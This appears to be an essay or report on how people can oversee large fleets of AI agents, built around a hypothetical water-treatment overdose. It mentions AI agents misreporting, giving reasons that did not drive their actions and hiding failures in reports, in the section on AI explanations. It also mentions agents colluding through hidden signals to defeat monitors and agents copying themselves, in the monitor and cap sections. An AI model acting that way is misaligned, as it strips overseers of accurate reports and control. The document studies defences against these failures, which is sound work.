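The comparison with managing people helps the manager only up to a point. Baum and colleagues note that a manager who delegates to people relies on their training and their tacit knowledge of the organisation. She can ask an employee whether he understands why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An agent has no professional upbringing, and talking to it may not change how it behaves afterwards. An employee who noticed that his pumping rhythm made the pipes shudder would probably tell someone, even if no rule required it. The manager therefore has to put much more in writing for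 an agent than for an employee.

### Setting limits in practice

Anticipatory oversight moves the manager's work to before and after the agents act. Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes hopeless as agents multiply. Planning, teaching, and learning can still work, because the manager can do them once for a whole class of agents.

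The manager of the pumping agents would begin by writing down what matters, because a limit on pump speed is not enough. Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still rush a passenger who cared most about arriving safely. A pumping agent can likewise stay within every limit on speed and pressure while putting saving electricity before clean water. The manager's instructions would therefore have to give steady pressure priority over saving electricity.

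She would also decide when an agent must stop and ask. For example, it might have to call the supervisor if pressure at any joint drops below that of the surrounding groundwater, because dirty water can then get in. Afterwards she would inspect the records and revise the instructions.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where this can go wrong, and an inquiry would look to a different person for each. The manager may have failed to specify that pressure matters. The engineers may have translated her instruction into the wrong number. The agent may not have complied with a correct limit, in which case the inquiry would question its supplier. Or the records may have shown the problem, but nobody inspected them properly.

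The utility gives up some savings, because cautious limits rule out some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. The manager also needs engineers to help her write the limits and people to inspect the results. And she has to foresee the danger, which is hard because the drop in pressure became easy to write into the instructions only after sixty people had fallen ill.

### Mandates that name an official

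A written limit is of little use to an inquiry if nobody can tell who approved it or which agents it covered. Blycha and colleagues propose attaching a legal mandate to every agent. In a government department, the mandate would record which officer's power the agent is using and what the agent may do with that power. Before each action, software outside the agent would check the action against the mandate and allow it, refuse it, forward it or send it to the responsible person.

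They compare this to someone who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. She is responsible for the trades that follow, even though she was not at her desk when they happened. In the same way, the manager could decide on Monday that no agent may double a chlorine dose, and the software would enforce her decision at 3:14 on Thursday morning.

The mandate must strictly limit what reaches her. If a serious decision takes five minutes, she can make 12 an hour, so the software can send her only one in 6,000 of the utility's actions. If it sent one in a hundred, she would have 720 an hour and would soon approve them all. Blycha and colleagues would therefore regulate the rate of such requests. If too many arrive, the system restricts what the agent may do or requires a second approver. It also records each approval under a person's name. They concede that none of these measures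 determines how carefully the person thinks.

Drafting the mandates also takes time. At two hours each, 1,200 mandates would occupy one person for more than a year. The utility would naturally write one mandate for each design and copy it, which is sensible except at a treatment works with an unusual water source.

Blycha and colleagues designed the system they describe, and they list testing it among the open questions. A simpler version would already help, such as adding each agent's limits to the utility's list of agents and their owners. But neither version would give owners more time to oversee their agents. If all 1,200 entries name the operations manager, the list will show that she was responsible for more agents than she could look after.

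### Automatic halts

A machine that stops itself doesn't need a supervisor to notice the problem first. A limit that could block orders would have prevented most of Knight Capital's losses.

A halt is harder to define for a water utility than for a trading firm. The firm loses some business when it stops trading, but a utility that stops its pumps may leave a hospital or a fire hydrant without water. A better halt would return the pump to a fixed, conservative setting and leave the agent disconnected until a person had investigated.

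False alarms also add up. If each agent halts needlessly once in a hundred days, the utility will have 12 such halts a day. After a few weeks, somebody will suggest making the system less sensitive, much as Uber had its software wait a second before braking.

A fault shared by many agents brings back the queue. If an update halts 300 agents, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one before restarting it, the last will wait ten hours. She will be under great pressure to restart them all with one click. The manager should decide beforehand how many agents one person may restart in an hour, and how the works will run while the others wait.

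Blycha and colleagues suggest a gentler mechanism that measures each agent against its usual pattern and narrows its powers when it deviates. This might have caught the short bursts on Tuesday, two days before anyone fell ill. But a learning agent also deviates from its usual pattern whenever it improves. A utility that restricted every such change would be safer, but its agents could not use what they learn.

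### AI that watches AI

An AI monitor can read all 72,000 actions an hour. Suppose that 72 are faulty, and that the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the normal ones. It will flag about 65 faulty actions and 719 normal ones. The human reviewer still has time to check only 120 of the flagged actions, and about one in twelve will be faulty, so she finds about ten faults an hour. With random checks she would find one roughly every eight hours.

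The monitor is an enormous improvement, and a utility with so many agents would be foolish to do without it. But unless the utility hires six more reviewers, the one it has will still miss most of the faulty actions that the monitor flags. The monitor may also fail to detect exactly the faults that the agents make.

The second limit is more serious. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, all three together miss one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same faulty sensor, they may all miss the same one in ten, and the second and third add nothing. Two copies of one AI model can likewise share a weakness. Blycha and colleagues cite experiments in which models rated their own output more favourably than that of other models, and others in which AI agents colluded through hidden signals. They recommend a monitor built on a different model from the one it watches.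 They would also let the monitor narrow an agent's powers but not widen them, so a monitor that makes a mistake or colludes can fail to stop an action but cannot authorise it.

A monitor that can only narrow an agent's powers may still do harm by narrowing them at the wrong moment, for example by blocking the agent from raising the chlorine when the water is truly contaminated. The utility also has to pay for the monitor, test it and plant errors for it to find, as it does for its human reviewers.

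### Caps on machines per person

The most direct remedy would be a legal maximum on the number of agents per person. An inspector could check it quickly by dividing the number of agents by the number of names on the rota, and a company could not avoid the limit by promising better software.

Limiting how many agents each person supervises would be expensive. At five agents for each supervisor, the utility would need 240 supervisors on duty at all times, or about 1,000 employees. At eleven, it would need 110 on duty. A utility that had to hire so many people would probably give up its agents, which would be a loss if the agents make the water safer.

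Any single cap would also be wrong for most machines. A supervisor might manage a thousand agents that read meters, but only one that controls chlorine during a flood. Companies could evade the cap by combining ten agents into one that does the same work. Some agents create helpers, so the number under one supervisor may change within hours. Blycha and colleagues, who worry about agents that copy themselves, want a ceiling that covers the whole collection of agents.

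A cap on workload would be harder to evade. The regulator could hold a drill in which thirty agents call for help at once, and count how many the supervisor can serve within a set time. It should then set her limit somewhat below that number. In an experiment and a simulation with several operators sharing a group of robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may work better when they have spare capacity. That evidence is modest, but the arithmetic of queues also supports leaving some capacity unused.

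A cap on growth would make more sense for the operations manager, who serves no calls. The utility might start with 50 agents of a new design and install the next 50 only after she has inspected a month of results. This delays the savings by months, but it ensures that the total reaches 1,200 only because she, or whoever holds the post, decided it should.

### When an AI explains what the agents did

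By the time the manager faces the regulator, an AI system will probably have searched the logs and summarized what happened. It may also have drafted her answer. If she only reads that draft aloud, the regulator learns no more from her than it could by questioning the software.

The accountable person can rely on the explanation, provided she has some way of finding out if it is wrong. Managers have long relied on instruments they could not build and specialists whose work they could not do. At TSB, Carlos Abarca had a letter from SABIS, and the regulator criticised him for not asking what it was based on.

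An AI's explanation needs at least as much scrutiny as a supplier's letter. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that hid their failures. They suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of what it did. This can show when the dose rose and by how much, but it is less useful for finding out why, because the record may contain no reason apart from the agent's own account.

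The manager has other evidence. A chemist can test a bottle of tap water without consulting any agent. An engineer can put the same false reading into a test rig and see whether the agent raises the dose again. If the agent raises the dose when the sensor reads low and stops when the sensor is replaced, that is evidence that the sensor caused the overdose, even if the AI's summary gives a different cause.

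She can then tell the regulator which parts of the explanation people have checked and which come only from the AI. She can also answer for the decision to use that AI and say how often it was wrong in tests. For some questions, the honest answer may be that nobody knows why the agent acted as it did, and the regulator may then ask why the agent is still running.

All of this requires the utility to keep people who understand water treatment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the work without AI. The utility could switch off the agents at one treatment works for a day each month and let the staff set the dose. The water might cost slightly more to treat that day, and a tired operator might make a mistake an agent would have avoided, so the maximum dose limit should still apply.
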